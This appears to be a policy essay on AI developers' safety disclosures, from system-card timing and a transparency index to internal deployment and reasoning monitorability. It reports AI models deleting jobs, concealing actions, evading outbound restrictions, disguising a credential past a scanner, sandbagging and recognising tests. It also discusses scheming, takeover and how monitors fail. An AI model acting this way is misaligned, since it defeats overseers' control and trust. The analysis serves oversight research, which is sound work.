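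People would probably not have acted very differently if they had seen the results earlier. The model was below the levels at which Google thought additional protection was necessary, and a regulator who saw the figures would most likely have allowed the release. The alert was still worth knowing about, because a government cyber agency could have asked for early access to the next version, and companies could have had a few more weeks to prepare for better-equipped attackers. The delay seems to have done little harm in this case, but nobody outside Google could have known that in April, because a model with much worse results would also have come out without published results.

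### Google's reason for waiting

Google denied any breach and said that it publishes a detailed technical report once for each model family, after the family becomes generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released only as an experimental version and then as a preview. There is a practical case for this policy, since preview models change quickly (Google released a new version of this one on 6 May) and running a complete set of tests on every revision would be slow and expensive.

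The updated card shows that Google could handle revisions without repeating every test. It repeated a subset of its cybersecurity tests on the May version, because the March version had triggered the alert in that area, and relied on the March results in the other areas. If those results were good enough to use in assessing a later version, they were good enough to publish for the version Google had tested. The label "experimental" also made no difference to what the public could do with the model, and it had not stopped Google from publishing benchmark scores at the launch.

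The scores and general test descriptions that Google eventually published contained nothing that would obviously help an attacker. Google could have published them in March if it had the results by then, so security does not explain the delay, though it would have been a stronger reason for withholding some details.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's first card came out. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that the model was "not a frontier model" and would therefore get no separate card. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with a model.

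OpenAI's defence is better than Google's in one respect. If the White House commitment covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, it never required OpenAI to publish a report on a model behind the frontier.

Whether GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier depends on the task. The benchmark tables in Google's two cards allow a rough check, using OpenAI's own figures for its models. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, below OpenAI's o3 (83.3%), o3-mini (79.7%) and GPT-4.5 (71.4%). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, it scored 54.6%, behind o3 (69.1%) but ahead of o3-mini (49.3%) and GPT-4.5 (38.0%). So "not a frontier model" was fair for science and more debatable for programming, the model's main selling point. In its announcement, *GPT-4.1*, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by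 the older GPT-4o 80% of the time.

Neither benchmark measures dangerous capabilities directly. A model that is good at programming may or may not be good at breaking into computers, and the only way to find out is to test it. OpenAI said it didn't publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but that conclusion depends on test results, and a card would have let others check it. A page stating which tests the company had run, and which results it had carried over from stronger models, would have been enough.

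Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities or had inferred from other models that it did not need to. This affected software developers most, because OpenAI at first offered the model only through its programming interface, and they had to build products without knowing how well it resisted misuse. Some figures emerged when OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.96 on resisting human attempts to talk it out of its safety rules, but only 0.23 on a harder academic test of the same ability, on which o3 and GPT-4o-mini did better. A developer planning a service for the general public could have used that second figure in April. Neither score measures how much the model could help someone who got past those rules.

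### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The two releases fit a wider pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, each on one flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover how the model is built, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

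| Company and model | Overall score (of 100) | Risk indicators met (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 5 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 |
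| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 |

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine kept unchanged. The researchers also scored several companies for the first time. But some companies stopped sharing some information they had previously given. OpenAI, for example, had described in some detail how it enforced its usage rules for GPT-4, but gave much less detail for o3. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

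The finding most relevant to the two releases is that 12 of the 13 companies published test results on their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested its risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help to sell a model while risk results may expose a company to lawsuits. They also record Google's reasons for leaving indicators unanswered, such as trade secrets and the danger of reverse engineering. Those reasons concern topics such as training data, computing power and costs, and none concerns the results of risk tests.

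The overall score treats every indicator as equally important, so disclosing how much water a training run consumed counts for as much as publishing risk results on time. The selective disclosure measure described earlier can correct for this, given a choice of weights. Google met 41 of 100 indicators, so its unweighted share is 0.41. Suppose an overseer deciding on a release cares only about the five indicators on risks and the five on mitigations (safeguards), and weights all ten equally. Google met one of the first group and two of the second, so its weighted share is 0.30:

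selective disclosure = 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11

The author calculated this figure, which does not appear in the Index. The positive result means that Google disclosed less of what this overseer needs than its overall score suggests. With all the weight on the five risk indicators, the figure rises to 0.21.

The same calculation for OpenAI gives 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35, which would mean it discloses the important items first. But the Index assessed OpenAI on o3, so the missing card for GPT-4.1 had no effect on its score. A company can do well on this measure by documenting its flagship model thoroughly, even if it barely documents its other models.

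### A reporting standard for risk tests

The Index's five risk indicators can serve as a short reporting standard, because each covers a specific item that a developer either publishes or does not. Below are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro's card as it stood on 9 May 2025.

| Item | What the developer must publish | Companies that met it (of 13) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | A list of the risks it considered when developing the model | 9 | Published, with defined levels for four areas |
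| Results at release | The results of risk tests it ran before release, at the same time as the model | 4 | Published weeks late |
| Means of repeating the tests | The code and prompts for the risk tests | 1 | Public for some tests only |
| Evaluation before release | The outside bodies that evaluated the model before release | 2 | Not named |
| Contracted evaluators | The parties it hired to evaluate the risks | 5 | Mentioned but not named |

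Wan and colleagues give the counts for four of these items. The count of two for evaluation before release was calculated by subtraction from the companies' scores.

Most of the list would take a developer little effort to disclose. Naming the outside testers takes a sentence, and the British lawmakers would then have known whether their government's institute had seen the model in time. Publishing the third item in full is harder to justify. Prompts for a biological weapons test may be hazardous, and a developer that trains on published questions will get good but meaningless scores. Google withholds some of its safety prompts from its own model developers for the second reason. Tiered disclosure suits this item better, with the developer publishing the scores and test conditions and sharing the prompts only with vetted evaluators.

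The list also omits the date of each test, which is missing from the Gemini card, and the score that would have led the company to act. Google reported that the model had passed the cybersecurity alert threshold but did not state the threshold in the text, so readers cannot judge how narrowly the model passed it. Similarly, an independent analyst cited by Transformer read OpenAI's biological test results for an earlier model, o1-preview, and could not tell whether they met the company's own definition of high risk. Developers should therefore have to publish their thresholds before they run the tests, and then report each score next to the relevant threshold.

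Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about new capabilities closer to when a company notices them. That would be a stricter rule than publication at release, since a company may know what a model can do long before releasing it.

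## Models used inside the company before outsiders know of them

Companies often use a model in their own work for months before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, states that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. It also cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. An outsider who relies on system cards learns about such a model when it is released, and by then the company may already have used it to build the next one.

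### Why internal use escapes the usual checks

Most checks on AI companies begin when a model is released. The White House commitment covered public releases, and developers normally publish a system card when they launch a product. A model used only inside the company triggers neither. California requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

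Stix and colleagues argue that a company also has less commercial incentive to make a model safe and reliable when only its staff will use it than when customers will. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so researchers may prefer to work without them. Developers already experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. Stix and colleagues admit that much of their comparison is speculative, because companies publish little about what they do internally.

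An internal model may also have far more access than a model that customers use through a website or programming interface. It may read the company's source code, run experiments on its computing clusters and change the code that trains its successors. A bad answer from a public chatbot usually affects one conversation, but a flaw that an internal model introduces into training code or data can affect every later model built with it, and staff may not notice for a long time.

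If a company uses one model to grade the next and the grader overlooks bad behaviour, the company may publish a false result in good faith. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company used its Claude models extensively to grade and monitor a new one, Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers spent tens of hours checking transcripts by hand and saw no sign that the graders were deliberately overlooking bad behaviour. Outsiders would still need to know that Claude models did the grading to decide how far to trust the scores.

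### Loss of control and hidden power

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two scenarios. In the first, a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research and then loses control of it. The model starts by cutting the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and independence. Then it meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews and people who want to change its goals. If it succeeds by working around them, training reinforces that behavior, and the model learns to gather resources and avoid supervision. Eventually it may make hidden copies of itself or alter the tools that monitor it.

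The scenario requires a model that pursues unintended goals and conceals them, which researchers call scheming. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which models schemed, but describe the attempts as incompetent. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos Preview had coherent hidden goals, and judged that the model could not reliably keep such goals secret. However, the company has tested its audits on models it trained to misbehave. In the latest of four such exercises, the audit missed a model that inserted bugs into code under particular conditions, although the company's monitoring caught it. An audit that finds no problems is therefore only moderate evidence against this scenario.

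Automated research could also make progress too fast for anyone to supervise. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a short calculation. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a company can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If an internal model raised the annual gain to nine times, the time t needed for one ordinary year's progress would be

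9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½ year

They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles, since a given gain takes half as long. If the rate tripled, the gain each year would be 27-fold, and an ordinary year's progress would take four months. The calculation shows how much a boost would matter if it happened, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues treat such an acceleration as one plausible course for AI up to 2030, alongside a slowdown and a continuation of current trends.

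In the second scenario, people misuse the model. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a system far ahead of anything outside the company, and use it to gain economic or political power. In the extreme case, they use it to help overthrow an elected government. Outsiders might notice nothing, because progress from better software does not require new data centres that they could see. This scenario is more speculative, since it assumes an enormous lead and people willing to exploit it. But it does not require a misaligned model, so tests of the model's behaviour would not reveal the danger. An overseer would need to know who has access and what they use it for.

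Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The agencies would then learn about the model while the company could still narrow access or add monitoring.

### Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, it announced the model and published the risk update and its *System Card* (2026). The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, Anthropic did not offer it to the general public and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

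Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important and overlooked detail. According to *Section 4a*, a reader's summary of the alignment chapter in the model's system card, staff ran about twelve assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the assessments missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only during monitored use by staff.

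When Mythos Preview met a technical obstacle, it sometimes ignored instructions and took steps that could cause damage. Twice it accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's computing cluster. Anthropic reports that the model was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. The number of cases depends on how much the staff used the model, and a hundred million outputs could include almost 200.

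The published test results probably understate the risk that Anthropic took in the first weeks. Unless the card states otherwise, its scores are for the final version of the model, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Staff had therefore been working with versions that behaved worse than the one outsiders read about. Anthropic describes several of those incidents in the card, which a document focused on release would not normally require.

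Critics dispute whether Anthropic should have published its discussion of Mythos's risks sooner. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing severe risks, requires such a discussion (1) when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model, and (2) within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post by an outside critic, argues that the company probably broke the first rule, because some partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April. The policy does not define public deployment, so Anthropic could reply that a small early trial does not count. It is harder to explain why a limited release counted in April but not before.

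The critic is less sure about the 30-day rule. If Anthropic had decided on 24 February that the model was covered, its discussion would have been due in late March. But the 30 days begin only when the company decides this, and the policy sets no date for the decision. Anthropic also called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves open whether the additional risk was significant. Starting the 30 days at the first internal use would avoid both problems.

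An outside overseer who knew about the model in February could have asked for a longer review or a smaller group of initial users. The smaller group would probably have helped more, since the most serious problems emerged in use. A national cybersecurity agency would also have been strongly interested in the model's ability to break into widely used software. Some officials may have known about the model, since Anthropic gave it to outside testers, including government organisations.

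### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The model could work on its own for very long periods. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal use of the model because of unwanted behaviour that its tests had not anticipated. By then it had restored limited access.

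In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results to a public software project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries. They presumably took the submission for an ordinary contribution rather than evidence of an incident. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner.

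After the pause, OpenAI built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer periods, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop them. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and missed only cases of low severity.

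This is a useful account of what went wrong, and most companies have published nothing comparable. But OpenAI does not report when the pause happened, how long it lasted, or how many users or incidents there were. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 95%, and an overseer deciding whether to allow renewed use might well treat those results differently. OpenAI also published the account several weeks after it began restoring access, so outsiders could not influence that decision. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

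### The disclosure questions

Both companies chose what to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common list of questions for them to answer. It defines an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks are AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that the company uses to build and run its models.

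This departs from Stix and colleagues, who define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. On their definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed when the first partner received it, although Anthropic's staff were still using it in the same way. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what the model does, and they call models that only the developer can use "unreleased models". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes one such model from the company's August 2026 report, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use.

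The questions fall into four categories:

- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, and what they can do. A large jump in hacking ability, for instance, may call for tighter security before any release.
- Usage: which tasks the models perform and how closely people supervise them. This indicates how far an error could spread before somebody notices it.
- Safety mitigations: what protections exist and whether the company has tried to defeat them. The authors also ask for scores on tests of misalignment and monitorability, since a monitor is less useful if the model can deceive it.
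- Governance: who may use the models, what they may not use them for, and what happens when a model misbehaves.

Three of the questions ask for quantities that companies rarely publish. One asks what share of the computing power used for internal inference (running trained models) goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before the report. The stated reason is that this would help outsiders estimate what those models can do, because more computing power can improve a model's results.

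The measure needs a clearer definition. Suppose a company spends 60% of its internal inference on an unreleased model and 40% on a public one, and uses both to write training code. Under the paper's definition, both models are internally deployed, so the share is 100%. But elsewhere the paper contrasts internally deployed models with public ones, which would make the share 60%. Because the measure leaves out total use, it would also stay the same if the company tripled its internal inference without changing the mix, even though an overseer would want to know about that kind of growth.

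Another question is whether models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. An answer about what models generally do may omit the runs that matter most, since a company could truthfully answer "minutes" even if a few of its models worked alone for days. OpenAI's model needed only an hour to get around its restrictions. The length of the longest runs, or the share that exceed a day, would be more useful.

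The authors also ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method. This is the most direct check on whether a model could alter its successors unnoticed. Here too, an overseer needs the total number of changes. If people review 95% of 1,000 changes a week, 50 go unreviewed, but at 10,000 changes, 500 do. The method matters because an engineer who glances at a summary written by another model provides less protection than one who reads the code.

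### Mythos Preview as a worked example

The table below applies shortened versions of all fifteen questions to Mythos Preview. Most answers come from the two documents of 7 April. The figure on suspected tests comes from Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

| Question | Published answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | |
| Relation to external models | A new model; partners received it after staff did. Staff used earlier versions | Partly answered |
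| Scores on relevant public benchmarks | Results on SWE-bench Pro (a software engineering test) and others | Answered |
| Share of internal inference | None | Blank |
| Difference from public models | Far stronger, especially at finding and exploiting software flaws | Answered |
| **Usage** | | |
| Tasks | Research, coding, data generation, model training, security and safeguards | Answered |
| Time without human steering | Often used for tasks lasting hours or days, with and without frequent human contact | Partly answered |
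| Share of training-pipeline changes that people review | The "large majority" of nontrivial code used directly in model development; only some research code | Partly answered |
| **Safety mitigations** | | |
| Protections in place | Automated monitoring, access controls, isolated test environments and code review | Answered, with redactions |
| Attempts to defeat them | Detection rates for several tests, including attacks by an outside tester | Answered, with redactions |
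| Misalignment and monitorability scores | Many results; Transformer reports that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts | Answered |
| **Governance** | | |
| Prohibited uses | The model may not manage access controls; no full list | Partly answered |
| Rules and reporting channels for staff | Staff report odd behaviour internally; a second employee must approve access to the model's weights | Partly answered |
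| Behaviours monitored and planned responses | Six routes to serious harm; responses include reversing the damage and retraining | Answered |
| Reviews of internal practice | Risk reports every three to six months | Answered |
| Who has access | "Widely deployed" in the company; no numbers or seniority | Partly answered |

Anthropic answers eight questions, partly answers six and does not answer one, which is a good result given that it did not write its documents to fit this list. The gaps are mostly missing quantities. Anthropic reports that staff use the model widely, but not how many do, and that people review the "large majority" of important code, but not whether that means 70% or 99%. Task length is also an imperfect substitute for how long the model works without steering, since an engineer may intervene several times during a day's work.

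The documents contain a good deal of evidence relevant to loss of control, covering the model's behaviour and how well monitors detect it. The main missing fact is how much of the model's work escapes human review. They contain much less evidence on hidden accumulation of power, because a reader cannot tell who has access or whether senior staff face the same restrictions as everyone else. All this information dates from 7 April, so it could not help outsiders assess the first six weeks of use.

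### Reports every 90 days

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Benchmark scores would be reported after each major update to an internal model, and at least every 90 days. They prefer separate reports to a section in each system card, because a company can use models for research and testing without releasing anything.

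A fixed reporting schedule is easy to enforce but can miss what happens between reports. Anthropic's 42 days of internal use before publication would fit between two quarterly reports, and so might a pause like OpenAI's. The rule on significant changes therefore matters more than the 90-day limit. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact definition of a significant change to future work, but they describe a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under it, a developer would update its report whenever something invalidated its previous argument that internal use was safe, and the length of the update would depend on how much the risk had grown. Charnock and colleagues would also require an update for any new use on privileged tasks, even if the developer believed that the old argument still held.

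The developer would still decide whether a change was significant, a weakness shared by Anthropic's 30-day rule. The first wide internal use of a more capable model would be a better trigger for a report because it has a date that others can check. Even then, the report would normally arrive after the change. An overseer who needs to act beforehand would need something closer to what Stix and colleagues recommend, a system card before internal use.

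### Company figures on AI doing AI research

Companies already publish some figures on how much their models contribute to the companies' own work. Stix and colleagues report that Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Anthropic reported that its staff had a mean fourfold productivity gain from using Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such figures are welcome but easy to misread. The share of code written by AI, for example, counts code for a routine test the same as code for a new training method.

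The productivity figure also does not show how much faster AI research is going. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research is the compression of two years of progress into one, which means doubling the speed. Suppose that staff complete a share s of the research process four times as fast, while the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. If the steps follow one another,

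overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/4)

If a fourfold speedup applies to half of research work (s = 50%), research goes 1.6 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold of two. If it applies to 80%, research goes 2.5 times as fast, which is above the threshold. Research reaches the threshold when s is two-thirds, so overseers need to know s as well as the fourfold figure to tell whether the threshold has been met.

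Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. That admission gives an overseer reason to look again soon. The model's improvement was above the company's previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to factors other than AI-accelerated research. To check that attribution independently, an overseer would need a breakdown of where research time goes.

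### Objections and replies

Developers' most obvious objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Details of an internal model's family could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and details of its use could expose a valuable research method. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details to regulators and auditors first and publishing them after a short delay. They think a broad public summary of usage, such as "coding assistance", is enough. They suggest reporting computing use in normalised figures, which show change relative to a baseline rather than actual amounts.

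Normalised figures and delayed disclosure are sensible compromises, but each removes some of the information an overseer needs. A normalised figure that rises from 100 to 200 could mean that internal research has gone from 1% of the company's computing to 2%, or from 40% to 80%. The public would learn that the share had doubled, but not how large it was. The proposal also doesn't set the length of the delay, and a company will want it to last as long as the information is commercially useful.

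Disclosure might also speed up the race between companies. If one reveals that it has moved much of its computing to automated research, its rivals may feel they have to follow. Proponents of limiting such figures to confidential reports argue that better oversight makes the remaining risk minimal. This is too optimistic, because a regulator can supervise each company more closely and still be unable to stop them all from accelerating, particularly if they are in different countries. But companies already advertise their productivity gains, so keeping computing shares secret may not slow the race much.

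The security objection is stronger. A detailed description of a company's monitoring could help attackers, and it could also help a misaligned model that came across it in its training data. Anthropic withheld details of known monitoring weaknesses for this reason. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour and are usually safe to describe, from safeguards, which catch particular violations and are easier to evade once somebody knows how they work. They propose sending details of the safeguards to vetted reviewers through secure channels and publishing a redacted account.

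Tiered disclosure works well here, provided that reviewers can challenge what the company removes. Anthropic marks many of its redactions with a reason, such as intellectual property or public safety. Internal staff can see the full text, and some external reviewers will too. Anthropic asks both groups to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. The arrangement would be stronger if the external reviewers also published their conclusions, so that the public did not have to rely only on the company's word that the redactions are justified.

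The paper is least convincing on the risk to companies' reputations. It concedes that summaries cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, and that pressure to publish may discourage companies from looking for problems. It answers that finding weaknesses early is in a developer's own interest, and that confidential reviews make companies more willing to cooperate. But if self-interest were enough, companies would already disclose much more. Confidentiality also removes the public pressure that might make a company fix a problem its regulator has no power to correct.

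For now, Charnock and colleagues leave developers to decide which facts go to the public and which to regulators. They name four disclosures to prioritise because they place little burden on companies: differences in capability from public models, protections in place, responses to concerning behaviour, and the share of pipeline changes that people review. They add that even the last of these might have to stay in private reports. The list omits who has access to the models and how long they run without human direction, so a company could make all four disclosures and reveal almost nothing about a small group's private use of a powerful model.

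The paper acknowledges that reports are also hard to verify, because an outsider cannot test a model that only the company can run. It argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record would count against them if a claim later proved false. But the record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the truth. Outside evaluators such as METR have begun to examine internal systems directly, though they depend on companies for access.

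## GPT-6 Astra: less readable reasoning and tests a model may recognise

An outside evaluator with access to a model can see what it does, but often not why. A model that fails a test of hacking skill may lack the skill or may have underperformed on purpose. Evaluators therefore also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra's chain of thought was a poorer guide to its behaviour than that of earlier models. Two outside evaluators also found that Astra often wrote about whether it was being tested.

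### Who can read a model's reasoning

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. On a hard problem, the model can use its earlier text as working memory, so someone reading this chain of thought may see what the model intends to do before it acts. Companies usually have a second model, called a monitor, read it and flag signs of misbehaviour for staff. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought and actions.

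The chain of thought is an incomplete record because a model does some of its computation without writing anything down. The reasons it does write may not be the ones that determined its answer. In some of OpenAI's tests, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change.

Most people have never had access to the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's reasoning models. When the company released the first of them, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and withheld the original. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the original for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the chain of thought to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that, as Gizmodo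 reports, called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI's staff and monitors read the raw text of Astra's reasoning, but the company does not provide it through its external interfaces, so outside evaluators see it only if OpenAI lets them. Apollo Research could read it on two of its three days of testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) read some of it, and also found that the programming interface did not consistently supply the summaries meant for users. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. AISI had intended to use them to monitor models during its cyber evaluations. A customer checking Astra's work would face the same gaps if they persist in ordinary use.

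### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a model a task and asking a monitor what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced the model's answer. The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases. One that catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72.

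The company compared monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Astra generally scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when the monitor had the chain of thought, with or without the actions. It scored higher when the monitor had only the actions and outputs. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote longer ones, most of the gap in the chain-of-thought scores closed.

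| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a specialised monitor caught, after an instruction to hide it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

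The first two rows show how well each model can control its chain of thought. A model that can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning could, in principle, also write reasoning that misleads a monitor. Astra follows such instructions far more often than Sol, though AISI found that Astra's control weakens over longer stretches.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. AISI's figures imply that Astra can solve problems about 8.6 times as long as Sol could without writing anything for a monitor to read. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, had to add imaginary longer tasks and assume that Astra would fail them all, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks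 used. Any exact figure is therefore doubtful, but it is fairly clear that Astra can do much more than earlier models without written reasoning.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which is reassuring. When the company gave Astra a secret mathematical task that required extended reasoning, a monitor with a full view always detected it. OpenAI concludes that the risk may largely be limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. This is reasonable for Astra, but judging by the table, the range of tasks that need little written reasoning appears to be growing quickly, so the reassurance may be much weaker for its successors.

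OpenAI published these findings on the day it released Astra, whereas Google took weeks to publish its capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders could see immediately that monitoring deserved less trust than before. OpenAI also promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but did not specify the limit. A regulator therefore cannot tell how close Astra is to it, or whether the next model will have crossed it.

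### OpenAI's case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, meaning that the company relies first on training the model to behave well. Monitoring is an additional layer that catches some failures and shows staff what to fix. On this view, Astra can be safer than Sol even though it is harder to monitor, because it misbehaves less.

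The argument holds if the evidence of better alignment is sound. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding tool, and had each model redo the final step in a simulation. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 of these flags and Sol 73.

But the monitor identified misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If false alarms are negligible, the number of flags is the number of misbehaviours multiplied by the monitor's detection rate. The two models would have misbehaved equally often if the detection rate for Astra was only 47% (34 ÷ 73) of the rate for Sol. That is a large difference, and other tests give little reason to think a monitor would miss so many openly destructive actions. Still, the detection rate for each model on these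 tasks is needed to work out how much of the improvement is real.

Astra also did better than Sol on tests that judged actions directly. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and made a forbidden shortcut available. Sol attempted the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In another, Sol tried to get round a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A less informative chain of thought cannot explain these differences, but they might arise if Astra recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI found that Astra speculated in writing about whether the hard cybersecurity problems were intentionally impossible.

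OpenAI made this limitation clearer after the release. On 9 September it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with evaluation awareness. The shorter safety overview prominently reports the fall in monitorability but does not mention evaluation awareness, so someone who read only the overview would not learn that the tests might also have become less reliable.

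### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions the possibility in its chain of thought. This method misses any recognition the model does not write down, so a model that writes less may appear less aware than it is.

A 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggests that ordinary training can produce evaluation awareness. The researchers tracked a model during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) intended to make it more capable. Written evaluation awareness in their alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% before the model had received safety training. The increase therefore did not depend on anyone teaching the model what safety evaluators wanted to see. These figures come from one training run and do not establish a general rate of increase.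 The researchers also found evidence that awareness affects behaviour, since models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test.

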